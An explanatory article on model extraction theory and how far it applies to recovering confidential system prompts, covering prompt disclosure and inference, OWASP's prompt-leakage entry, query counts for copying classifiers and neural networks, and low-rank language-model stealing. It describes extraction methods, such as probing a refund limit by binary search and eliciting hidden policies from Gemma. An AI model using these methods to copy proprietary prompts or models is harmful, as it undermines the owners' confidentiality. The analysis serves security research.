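# Model extraction theory and the confidentiality of system prompts

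## What is a confidential system prompt, and what would count as copying it?

A system prompt is text that a company places before a user's message to steer a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It may give the assistant a name and a tone, state the date, list what the assistant may do, and set rules for awkward cases. Users normally see only the replies. The prompt is confidential if the company intends to keep it secret. Users then have what computer scientists call black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's code, its hidden text or its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training).

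Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. Computer scientists have long studied how many queries it takes to build a copy of a given accuracy. Outsiders also know a hidden prompt only through answers, so we can ask how much of the prompt they could rebuild from those answers, and what the company would have to withhold to prevent that. The answers depend heavily on what counts as rebuilding a prompt.

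### How a model turns a prompt into a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, from a fixed list of many thousands. Given a sequence of tokens, the model scores every token on the list as a possible next token. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula converts them into token probabilities, which add up to one. The software uses these to pick a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

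The system prompt comes in at the start. The application joins it to the user's message, with markers to show where each begins, and the model receives the whole as one sequence. Write p for the system prompt, x for the user's message and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the reply. The probability of a whole reply y is then a product:

P(y | p, x) = P(y₁ | p, x) × P(y₂ | p, x, y₁) × P(y₃ | p, x, y₁, y₂) × …

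The prompt p appears in every factor, so it can shift the odds of every word the user sees, though for many words it barely does.

How the software picks a token depends on a setting called temperature, T. The software divides each logit z by T before it computes the probabilities, so that token i gets

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the first rises to about 87%, and as the temperature approaches zero, it approaches 100%. At ordinary temperatures, the same question can get different replies, so someone who sees only the text must ask repeatedly and count the replies to estimate the probabilities.

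Some users don't need to do the counting, because their API returns token probabilities along with the text. An API, or application programming interface, lets other programs send messages to a model and receive its replies. Many APIs also let the customer set the temperature. A chat window usually offers neither token probabilities nor a temperature setting.

The hidden part of the sequence often holds more than the system prompt. In *Hidden Context Exposure*, an article on a Taiwanese developer site, Eric (2026) also lists documents that the application has looked up for the current request and descriptions of the tools that the model may call. Eric's main point is that this text is hidden only in the sense that it does not appear on the user's screen. The model has to read the text to follow it, and labelling a passage as a system instruction does not prevent the model from repeating it,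 because the label does not restrict access as encryption or a database's access rules would.

### One invented prompt and three things to copy

Take an invented prompt for a shop assistant:

1. You are the assistant of an online shop that sells kitchenware.
2. Write warmly and plainly, in no more than three sentences.
3. Approve refunds of up to $50 yourself. Pass larger requests to a member of staff.
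4. If two products suit the customer equally well, suggest the shop's own brand.
5. If a customer reports that a pressure cooker has burst, discuss nothing else and give the safety team's number.

The second line affects every reply. The refund threshold shows only when somebody asks for a refund, and the preference for the shop's own brand is visible only as a tendency over many recommendations. The pressure-cooker rule may apply once in ten thousand messages, or never.

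Someone trying to copy this prompt might want its exact text, character for character, in which case an accurate paraphrase would not count as a copy. Exact wording matters if the company claims the text as its property, or if the prompt contains something like a password, which is useless with one wrong character.

A competitor might care only about how the model answers with the prompt in place. "Be friendly, keep it short, refund anything up to fifty dollars" shares few words with lines 2 and 3 but could still produce much the same replies. A functional copy is a different prompt or program that behaves like the original on the inputs of interest. Whether something qualifies therefore depends on which inputs are chosen. Let D be the mix of messages that customers really send, p the original prompt, and q the copied prompt. For each message, the total variation distance is the largest gap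 between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of replies. It is 0 when the two behave identically and 1 when they never give the same reply. Averaging this distance over D gives a single score for the copy.

A copy might reproduce the first four lines perfectly but lack the fifth, the pressure-cooker rule. If that rule affects the reply to only one message in ten thousand, the average distance is at most 0.0001. The copy would then score as nearly flawless, even though it may fail a customer whose pressure cooker has burst.

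A raw score can also overstate how good a copy is, because a model with no hidden prompt already writes politely and would probably tell the owner of a burst cooker to seek help. The base-model baseline is how closely this bare model matches the target, and only improvement over that baseline should count toward a copy's success.

The last target is intent, meaning what the prompt's author wanted and why, including rules that rarely or never show in outputs. It covers the burst-cooker rule and the reason for the $50 figure. Perhaps staff time costs more than a small refund, or perhaps the shop has had trouble with fraud above that sum. The text and the replies would be the same either way. Intent can also conflict with the text. If the owner meant $50 per order and the model applies line 3 to each item, a perfect copy of the wording would reproduce that mistake.

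Recovering one target does not always mean recovering the others. Anyone with the exact wording can reproduce the behaviour by running it on the same model with the same settings, though the same wording may work differently on another model. The behaviour alone does not determine the wording, because many texts produce the same replies. The wording contains only as much of the intent as the author wrote down.

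### Disclosure and inference

How a prompt is obtained matters as much as what is obtained. Disclosure happens when a model's reply contains all or part of its own system prompt. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported disclosure from all 41 commercial models it tested, but it counted a success when repeated answers agreed with each other, without a true prompt to compare them with.

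Inference means working out a prompt's contents from replies that do not state them. If the shop assistant approves a $45 refund but passes a $55 request to a colleague, a customer who sees both replies knows that the limit lies between the two amounts, even though neither reply mentions a limit. Researchers call this prompt inversion when the aim is to recover the prompt's wording. A company can block replies that contain passages of its prompt, which may stop a disclosure, but this filter would not catch the two refund replies.

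Disclosing a prompt's wording can differ from disclosing its content, as a small test by Eric illustrates. Eric wrote a fictitious hidden policy with one distinctive code string and three facts: a threshold, a routing code and the name of an archive queue. He put the policy in one of four places (the system prompt, a block labelled as developer instructions, a retrieved note or a tool description), and Google's open model Gemma 4 answered 40 requests at a temperature of 0.7. Half of the requests asked only for a public summary, and the other half also asked for the policy.

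The exact code string appeared in 10 of those 20 replies, while 19 replies gave at least two of the three facts correctly. Nine of the other ten replies failed to match exactly because the model had put a backslash before each underscore. A strict character comparison would count half of the attempts as failures, although a reader would have learned the policy from nearly all of them.

None of the 20 plain summaries contained the policy. This is only slightly reassuring, because Eric looked for the policy only within individual replies, and repeating one summary task gives an observer little to infer from. Five runs per condition are also too few to rank the four hiding places. Eric had predicted that their exact counts would differ by no more than one, but they were 2, 2, 4 and 2, and Eric reported that the prediction had failed.

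### Why companies hide prompts, and why some publish them

One reason for secrecy is commercial. People often think of system prompts as the "secret sauce" behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* (2024), and companies usually guard them closely. Zheng and colleagues point out that writing them takes considerable engineering effort, and at least one company has gone to court to claim its prompt as a trade secret.

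The other reason is security. A prompt can show which exceptions its author allowed, and Zheng and colleagues argue that a person who knows an exception can frame a forbidden request to fit it. For example, a customer who knows about the shop's $50 limit might split a $90 claim in two.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes some of its system prompts. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, recorded the first batch in August 2024, which contained prompts for three models, each dated 12 July 2024. VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts winning praise for transparency* reported that uncovering hidden prompts had by then become "a hobby of sorts" for people who try to get around models' restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* reported that Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations,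 promised to log future changes but did not explain the policy. Outsiders gave their own explanations. VentureBeat's headline was about transparency, and Willison valued the prompts because they can work like documentation that the providers never thought to publish elsewhere.

Anthropic's release is narrower than the headlines suggest. According to *System prompts*, Anthropic's documentation page for the published texts, a system prompt opens every conversation in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps. It supplies current information, such as details of Anthropic's products, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. An earlier version of the page gave the current date and code formatting as examples. Much of this is mundane, and a user would notice it within a few conversations.

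For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use versions that Anthropic does not publish. Updates to the app prompts also don't apply to the API, where a business can write its own prompt, so the shop assistant's five lines would stay hidden whatever Anthropic published. Researchers can still check a recovered prompt against the published text, provided that the prompt comes from a chat that used the published version.

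### How OWASP's risk list treats prompt leakage

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, including a top ten for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition of the top ten added system prompt leakage, in seventh place. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* states that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that no one should use it as a security control.

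OWASP reasoned that the damage comes from what developers put into prompts and what they rely on prompts to do. If a prompt contains a password, the mistake was storing it there. If a prompt tells the model which users may change which records, the developer is relying on a system that people can persuade to ignore those rules. In one of OWASP's examples, the prompt for a bank's chatbot sets a transfer limit of $5,000 a day. OWASP recommends enforcing such limits in predictable software outside the model and having an independent system inspect the model's replies, since training a model not to reveal its prompt doesn't guarantee that it won't. For the shop, this means that the payment system should refuse an automatic refund above $50 and add up a customer's claims, whatever the assistant has agreed to.

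The 2025 entry also briefly covers inference. OWASP wrote that attackers who haven't seen the prompt's wording "will almost certainly be able to determine many of the guardrails" and formatting rules just by using the application, but it gave no measurements to support this. The claim is plausible for the three-sentence limit in the shop's prompt and much less plausible for the burst-cooker rule.

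OWASP's advice addresses the security reason for keeping a system prompt secret, but not the commercial one. A rival shop could reproduce the assistant's manner and refund policy without bypassing an access check or stealing a password.

OWASP (2026) issued the next edition on 3 August. It renamed system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure" and ranked it eighth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* explains that the category now covers developer instructions, retrieved policy text and tool descriptions as well as the system prompt. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, saw the entry as gaining prominence, although it had slipped one place. Meiri works for Akamai, which was about to offer its customers a detector for this kind of probing. In OWASP's announcement, a month after the release, the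 list's founder Steve Wilson said that security must assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and must put enforceable controls around what it can reach, which applies the 2025 entry's reasoning more broadly.

The definition changed along with the name. By Eric's account, it covers unauthorised extraction, inference or reconstruction of the hidden text, and SecureFlag uses the same three terms. The definition now includes working out the refund threshold from a series of ordinary replies, though SecureFlag adds that exposure matters for security only when the content materially helps an attacker.

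OWASP lists copying the model itself under a different heading. The 2025 edition dropped its entry for model theft, as Real Python notes, and in 2026 model cloning falls under "unbounded consumption", the entry on excessive use of a model. In that entry, OWASP advises companies to limit how many requests any one source can make in a given period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

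## What does model extraction theory prove about copying a model through its answers?

A cap on queries protects a model only if copying it takes more queries than the cap allows. Model extraction theory is an attempt to count the queries needed, and its results range from three for a simple formula to more than four billion for a neural network only twelve units wide. The number depends on the kind of model, how much information each answer contains, and how closely the copy has to match the original.

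Most of this work concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. A classifier might label a message as spam or not spam, or identify which of ten digits a picture shows. Theorems about language models are more recent and build on this simpler case.

### The extraction experiment

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) defines the problem for the cloud services of the time, which kept a customer's model on their own servers and charged for each prediction. The target model is a function f. Its input x is a list of d numbers called features, such as a loan applicant's age and income. Its output is a category, or label, and sometimes also a confidence value, the probability that the model gives to that label. The copier picks inputs, reads the outputs and builds a function f̂ that should behave like f.

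Tramèr and colleagues scored f̂ in two ways. Test error is the share of inputs resembling the training data on which f and f̂ disagree. Uniform error is the same share for inputs drawn evenly from everything the model could accept, which they estimated from 10,000 random inputs. The two scores can differ because most possible inputs look nothing like real ones. A rival who wants to offer the same service cares mainly about test error, while uniform error may matter more to someone searching for an unusual input that gets past a fraud detector.

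Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, turned this into a formal definition. Fix a class F of candidate models, a way of measuring error and a tolerance ε. A server holds one member of the class, f*. The attacker knows F but not which member the server holds. They may send up to q queries, choosing each one in the light of the earlier answers, and must then name an f̂. An ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ is a strategy for which

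Pr[Err(f̂) ≤ ε] ≥ γ for every f* in F,

where the probability comes from the attacker's own random choices. If ε is 0.01, q is 500 and γ is 0.95, the strategy gets within an error of 0.01 at least 95 times in 100, using no more than 500 queries, whichever model in the class it faces.

This standard is demanding because the guarantee must hold for every f*, so a single difficult function in F can break it. But the definition also makes the attacker's task easier by assuming they know F from the start. For many simple models, that means they know the whole formula except the numbers in it.

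Learning theorists had studied almost the same problem as model extraction since the 1980s, when Dana Angluin analysed what a learner can work out by asking questions. In learning with membership queries, the learner makes up an example and asks an oracle which category it belongs to. The wider field of active learning covers any learner that chooses which examples to ask about.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that an active learning algorithm that can make up its own examples is also a model extraction attack, with the same number of queries and the same chance of success. In their short proof, the attacker runs the learning algorithm and sends its queries to the server. Impossibility results for learning also apply to extraction, because an attack that violated one would itself be a learning algorithm that violated it.

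One result that carries over concerns decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of branching tests. For trees with yes-or-no inputs, Kushilevitz and Mansour had found a learning method whose number of queries is polynomial in the number of inputs, the size of the tree and 1/ε. This means the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of those quantities. Theorists usually treat polynomial growth as feasible and exponential growth, where each added unit multiplies the count, as infeasible. But a polynomial with a large enough power can also be impractical.

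### Three unknowns and three answers

Logistic regression is a standard model for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and an offset β, and converts the total t into a probability with the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)):

f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + β).

The formula has d + 1 unknowns: d weights and one offset. Anyone who sees the probability p can recover the total by computing ln(p/(1 − p)). Each confidence value therefore gives one linear equation in the unknowns, and d + 1 linearly independent equations determine them all.

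An example model has two features, with weights of 1 and −2, and an offset of 0.5. Someone trying to copy it knows the formula but not these three numbers, and sends it three inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Confidence p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8176 | 1.5 | w₁ = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ = −1.5 − 0.5 = −2 |

Apart from rounding, the copy now matches the original on every input, including those the copier never sent. Two queries would have left infinitely many possible models. Three badly chosen queries can also fail. With the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), for example, the copier can't determine w₂, because x₂ is always zero.

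The number of queries needed does not depend on the size of the training data. Even if a company used a million records to arrive at those three numbers, three queries would recover them. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that this could undermine a service that recoups its training costs by charging per prediction. When they tried the method on two-category models, it needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform.

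### Finding a threshold from labels alone

Suppose the service hides the probability and answers only "yes" or "no". It answers "yes" when the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens when the total is positive. Each answer then gives at most one bit of information.

If the copier holds x₁ at 0.1, the total is 0.6 − 2x₂, so the label flips from yes to no at x₂ = 0.3. A copier who knows only that the flip lies between 0 and 1 can start in the middle. Setting x₂ to 0.5 returns no, so the flip lies below 0.5. Next, 0.25 returns yes and 0.375 returns no, so the flip lies between those two values. Each query halves the remaining interval. Ten queries narrow it to less than a thousandth, and twenty to less than a millionth. Binary search takes about log₂(1/ε) queries to reach a precision of ε. No other strategy can do much better, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 cases.

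A second search with x₁ held at 0.9 finds a flip at x₂ = 0.7. The line through the two flips is the boundary between yes and no. The copier has used about 20 queries to approximate the boundary closely, whereas three queries were enough to copy the whole model when the service returned probabilities. Further queries for labels can't recover the size of the weights and offset, only their proportions, because weights of 2 and −4 with an offset of 1 would produce the same labels for every input.

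Most of the efficiency comes from choosing the inputs. A learner given random labelled points needs about 1/ε of them, or roughly a thousand for the precision that binary search reaches in ten queries, because random points seldom land near where the label flips. The gap persists with more features. For a linear boundary in d dimensions, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give about d/ε random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, while an existing active-learning method needed only about 2d·log(1/ε) chosen queries in experiments. They found that nine cents' worth of queries at Amazon's prices would extract most of the linear classifiers they tested, without using confidence values.

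### What extraction cost in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts on two live services, Amazon and BigML. Every copy below agreed with its target on all tested inputs.

| Service | Model | Data set | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
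| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

A decision tree has no weights to solve for, so the BigML attacks relied on confidence values instead. These often differ from one end point of a tree to another, so the researchers could use them to identify which end point an input had reached. They mapped the tree's tests by varying one feature at a time and searching for the values at which the confidence changed.

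The obvious defense was to stop returning confidence values, but this only increased the number of queries needed to copy a model. For logistic regression with several categories, attacks using only labels reached more than 99.9% agreement with the original model, with about 100 times as many queries. Copying the digits model, for example, took 65,000 queries instead of 650. For models with two categories, searching along the boundary took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations. A less exact method retrained a copy on points near the copy's current boundary and matched the original on more than 99% of tested inputs after 827 queries.

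Neural networks were harder to copy from labels. An average of 108,200 queries produced copies that agreed with their targets on 99.16% of test data and 98.24% of uniformly drawn inputs. With confidence values, an average of 5,410 queries was enough for more than 99.9% agreement. All these targets were tiny by later standards, and the largest of the neural networks had 2,225 unknown parameters. The figures are therefore more useful for the ratio between the two settings than for estimating how many queries it would take to copy a current model. Services could also keep returning confidence values but round them or add noise, a defence that has been partly successful.

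### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates several meanings of "agreement". Suppose a digit reader mistakes some handwritten sevens for ones. A copy with high accuracy reads those sevens correctly, while a copy with high fidelity makes the same mistakes. A rival who just wants a good digit reader would prefer accuracy, but someone who wants to practise fooling the original on a private copy needs fidelity.

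Functional equivalence is the extreme case of fidelity, where f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible input, including unlikely ones. Two functionally equivalent models can still have different weights. Many neural networks consist of layers of units called ReLUs. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights and offset going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's behavior unchanged, as does reordering the units within a layer. A copier who sees only answers can therefore identify a family of equivalent networks but can't tell which one the company owns.

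Jagielski and colleagues built an attack for each goal. To copy a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), they solved for its weights directly, using answers with many decimal places. The copy agreed with the original on all test samples. The method needs on the order of h·log h + dh queries for h hidden units and d inputs.

One way to copy a large image classifier is to train a new network on its answers. This method scaled to a target trained on a billion images, but it could not reach perfect fidelity. Training involves random choices, and even small variations in the order of the hardware's arithmetic can make two runs produce different networks.

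### Three reasons why extraction can be hard

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no efficient method can guarantee functional equivalence for neural networks in general. Their proof uses a family of networks that output zero almost everywhere.

The building block is a group of three ReLUs that produces a tent-shaped bump in response to one input feature. The bump rises above zero only inside a chosen interval. Each of k features gets its own bump with a height of 1. The network adds the bumps, subtracts k − 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. The total is positive only when all k features are close to the centres of their intervals. The network needs 3k units in its widest layer.

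Now suppose each feature can take p different values, and we divide its range into p intervals. There are p^k ways to choose one interval per feature, and each choice gives a different network. A query that hits the right combination identifies the network. Any other query returns zero and eliminates at most one candidate, so in the worst case the copier needs about p^k queries. Pixels in ordinary digital images have 256 possible values. With k = 4, the network is 12 units wide and p^k is 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion. With k = 8, p^k is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and that many queries would take almost 600 million years at a thousand a second. Returning the full numerical output instead of a label makes no difference, because the output is almost always zero.

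The same networks are trivial to copy if the copy only has to match the original on typical inputs. A function that always returns zero takes no queries to build, and for k = 4 it disagrees with the original on at most one input in 4.3 billion. The hardness result therefore concerns rare behaviour, like the burst-cooker rule in the shop's prompt, and offers little reassurance to a company worried about a copy of its everyday service.

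A copier may also be unable to confirm that a copy is perfect. Jagielski and colleagues proved that checking whether two neural networks give the same output for every input is NP-hard, even for someone who can read all the weights of both. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large group of problems with no known efficient general solution.

The proof uses one such puzzle, subset sum, in which the task is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. With the list 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 14, the answer is yes, because 5 + 9 = 14. One network in the proof always returns zero. The other takes a yes-or-no input for each number in the list and returns something other than zero only if the selected numbers add up to the target. The two networks are equivalent exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast test for equivalence would also solve subset sum.

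This is why experimenters measure agreement on samples. If two models differ on one input in 10,000, a test with 10,000 random inputs has about a 37% chance of finding no difference.

Jagielski and colleagues took their last argument from earlier work on deep random networks, whose weights are random rather than trained. The argument applies to statistical-query learners, which use only noisy averages of their data. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is one of them. The number of examples such a learner needs to copy a deep random network grows exponentially with the network's number of layers.

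This bound applies to random networks, and networks that do useful work may be much easier to learn. The bound also doesn't cover attackers who solve for the weights from individual, precisely chosen answers, as Jagielski and colleagues did with their smaller networks.

### Deep networks from labels alone

Since 2020, cryptographers have treated extracting a neural network as code-breaking, with the weights as the secret key. Their attacks use the fact that a ReLU network's output changes linearly with its input until a unit switches on or off, which changes the slope. A copier who sees the raw numerical outputs can find many of these switching points and work out the first layer's weights from them. They can then calculate what the first layer passes to the second, and repeat the process. By 2024, cryptographers had attacks of this kind in which the number of queries and the computing time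 were both polynomial in the number of units.

A service that returns only labels hides the slopes. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that several groups had described this restriction as a defence against functionally equivalent extraction, and they present an attack that works without the slopes. They estimate that the number of queries includes a factor of 2ⁿ for a network with n neurons, and that the computing time grows even faster.

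Later that year, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) presented an attack that avoids exponentially many steps on networks that meet certain conditions. The attack uses the boundary between two labels, such as "dog" and "car". This boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches, so a copier can detect the neuron indirectly by following the boundary until it bends. Carlini and colleagues reported recovering 935,370 parameters from an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. They estimated that the attack by Chen and colleagues would have needed 2²⁵⁶ steps on the same network.

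Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their method can miss a neuron that plays no role in shaping the boundary, but thought this unlikely in normally trained networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a related problem that was a serious obstacle. In accurate, trained networks, some neurons stayed on through very large numbers of queries. In deeper layers, finding an input that switched such a neuron off could take exponentially many queries. If a neuron never switches off, a copier cannot recover its weights directly, but ignoring it makes the rest of the copy inaccurate.

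The remedy was to infer the neuron's combined effect from the layer after it. The resulting copy gives the same outputs as long as the neuron stays on, which is extremely likely for any given input. The copy is not functionally equivalent to the original, because it may be wrong on the rare inputs that switch the neuron off.

The million-parameter result also did not show that an outsider could carry out the whole attack through an ordinary interface. One step of the attack by Carlini and colleagues works out which side of a switching point turns a neuron on. They had tested this step on trained networks with access to the networks' internals, as Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) explain in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*.

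The 2026 paper replaced that step with a calculation on data the copier has already collected, and then reported a complete attack using labels alone. The target networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and had learned to classify pictures of digits or clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs. Because the inputs were noise, this figure is closer to a uniform error than to a test error. The networks had at most 96 hidden neurons and were far smaller than the one in the 2024 experiment.

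All these attacks assume that the copier knows the number of layers and neurons, can submit any numbers as input, and faces a network that calculates with high precision. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, dropped the first assumption but still needed raw outputs. They guess the width of a layer, starting at one neuron, and attempt the extraction. If the guess is too high, the weights they recover for the next layer end in a string of zeros, one for each excess neuron. Hiding a network's layout is therefore weak protection when the service returns raw outputs.

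*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that nobody has worked out how many queries a complete extraction requires for many other kinds of model.

### Language models with a simple structure

A chatbot doesn't fit the assumptions of these attacks. Its input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, so a copier cannot change it by a tiny amount, and its output is a random continuation instead of a fixed label. The theory of language model extraction therefore ignores the network inside and treats the model as a set of probabilities over sequences.

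A language model can be described as a table with a row for every possible opening of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that opening. In general, every row could be different, and no one could learn the table without examining all of it. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be written as weighted sums. If the rank is S, an opening affects what follows only through S numbers, however long the opening is. For a hidden Markov model, an early kind of language model that moves between S internal states, the rank is at most S.

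*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that a copier can efficiently learn any low-rank language model. In each query, the copier supplies an opening and receives one random continuation, without probabilities. Let S be the model's rank, O the number of different tokens, T the sequence length and η the permitted error. With probability at least 1 − η, the algorithm produces a copy within total variation distance η of the original, using a number of queries and computing time polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. The copy can then generate any amount of text without further queries.

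The method looks for a small set of openings at each position whose rows can represent all the others. It also learns how adding a token changes the mixture of those rows. The main difficulty is that small estimation errors at each step can multiply until the generated text is unrelated to the original. Liu and Moitra prevent this by moving the estimate back towards a valid set of probabilities after every token.

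Being able to choose the queries matters a great deal here too. Hidden Markov models can encode a problem called noisy parity, in which each answer depends on whether a secret selection of bits adds up to an odd or even number, and some of the answers are wrong. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve it from random examples. But a learner who chooses the bits can find which ones matter by changing one at a time and repeating each query to average out the errors.

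The theorem applies to a modern chatbot only if the chatbot's table has low rank. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found evidence of a similar property. When they built tables from logits instead of probabilities, the tables had approximately low rank for a wide range of modern models. They could use this structure to generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsensical.

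The same researchers then proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can copy a model whose logit table is close to low rank (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*). The algorithm needs more access than Liu and Moitra's method, because every query must return the scores of all possible next tokens. They also ran a simplified version on a small model trained on children's stories. The copy wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

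The proof also requires a better fit than the researchers measured. In an open model with about a billion parameters, the error of the best approximation fell roughly in proportion to 1/d^0.1, where d is the rank of the approximation. At that rate, raising the rank from 5 to 500 would cut the error by only about 37%, and halving the error would require raising the rank about a thousandfold. The theorem requires the error to fall much faster, as 1/d^C for some sufficiently large constant C. Golowich and his co-authors acknowledge this difference, but still regard the result as the first complete learning guarantee for a plausible description of modern language models. The theorem's bound is polynomial, but its exponent isn't stated, so it can't be used to calculate how many queries it would take to copy any commercial chatbot.

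## How far does the theory carry over from models to hidden prompts?

Nobody has proved an extraction theorem for hidden prompts. Model extraction theory applies to them only by analogy, and the analogy holds only as far as prompts meet the theory's assumptions. Hidden prompts look like an easy case because there is much less to recover. A system prompt changes what a language model does without changing its weights, so someone who knows which model a company uses is missing only the prompt's text, perhaps a few hundred words, whereas someone copying the model is missing billions of numbers.

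Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, describe a service with a short formula. In the letters used so far, it is

y = f(M(x | p)),

where M is the model, p the system prompt, x the user's message and y what the user sees. The function f stands for anything the application does to the model's output before showing it. For a simple chatbot, f does nothing. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, may show the user only a click or a final answer, so f discards most of what the model wrote.

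In their extraction experiment, Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that the copier knows the class of candidates, can send any query and gets the exact answer each time. They also assume that the target never changes and that the measure of the copy's error is set beforehand.

### The class of candidates

If the copier knows M and f, there is one candidate service for each possible prompt p. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible 100-token prompts, which is too many to try one by one. But if each yes-or-no answer halved the number of remaining candidates, 1,661 answers would in principle be enough to identify the right one.

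Different candidate prompts must also behave differently, or no number of queries could tell them apart. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) proves that they do, for a model with known weights that samples its replies at a temperature of 1. In the proof, each candidate receives a penalty for every reply, and the penalty is higher when the candidate makes that reply less probable. The average penalty is the sum of a term that is the same for all candidates and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the candidate's probabilities are from the true prompt's and is zero only if they are identical. The true prompt therefore has the lowest average penalty. If the model's weights come from ordinary training with a random start, the chance that another prompt ties with it is zero.

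This result does not include a query count, and the differences it relies on can be tiny. Suppose two versions of the shop's prompt differ by one comma, and each reply provides, on average, a millionth of a bit of evidence for the true version. Reaching odds of a thousand to one would then take about ten million replies, so for practical purposes the two prompts produce the same replies.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely put a model into different internal states. Its algorithm uses those states to reconstruct the exact prompt token by token, but a user with black-box access can't see the states.

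The copier may not know M either. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes that the copier can collect replies from a web service and has full access to the underlying model. This is realistic if the service runs on an open model and the company names it. Otherwise the copier has to identify the model from replies that an unknown prompt has altered.

Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, tested a method that identifies the model behind a service by comparing the service's replies with those of 27 candidate models. They tested it on 12 models, each running under 18 hidden prompts. The right model was always among the candidates in this comparison. The method ranked it first in 80.6% of cases and in the top three in 90.3%, while the best earlier method ranked it first in 48.1%.

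Not knowing which model is in use adds few bits to the problem. Identifying one of 27 models takes fewer than five bits, compared with 1,661 for the 100-token prompt. But an outsider who picks the wrong model will judge every candidate prompt by the wrong probabilities. A company may also have trained its model further on private data, in which case no outsider can run the same model.

### Choosing the queries

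Zheng and colleagues assume that an outsider can send any text to a chat service, subject to rate limits and cost. This assumption holds up fairly well. Some rules in a prompt can even be found by binary search, the theory's most efficient method. If a shop's refund limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 64, binary search finds it in six requests, provided that the assistant applies the limit reliably. There is no similar way to halve the possibilities for an instruction like "write warmly and plainly".

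Services also restrict what users can ask. *AdaptPrint* ran the standard questions of three earlier model-identification methods through a filter that rejects messages unrelated to the service's subject. The filter rejected 133 of 144 questions from one method, 399 of 450 from another and 112 of 180 from the third. It rejected only 3 of 54 questions that *AdaptPrint* had written to suit each service. The questions were meant to identify models rather than prompts, but a copier probing a prompt with unusual inputs would meet the same filter. A rejection would still show roughly where the service's subject ends.

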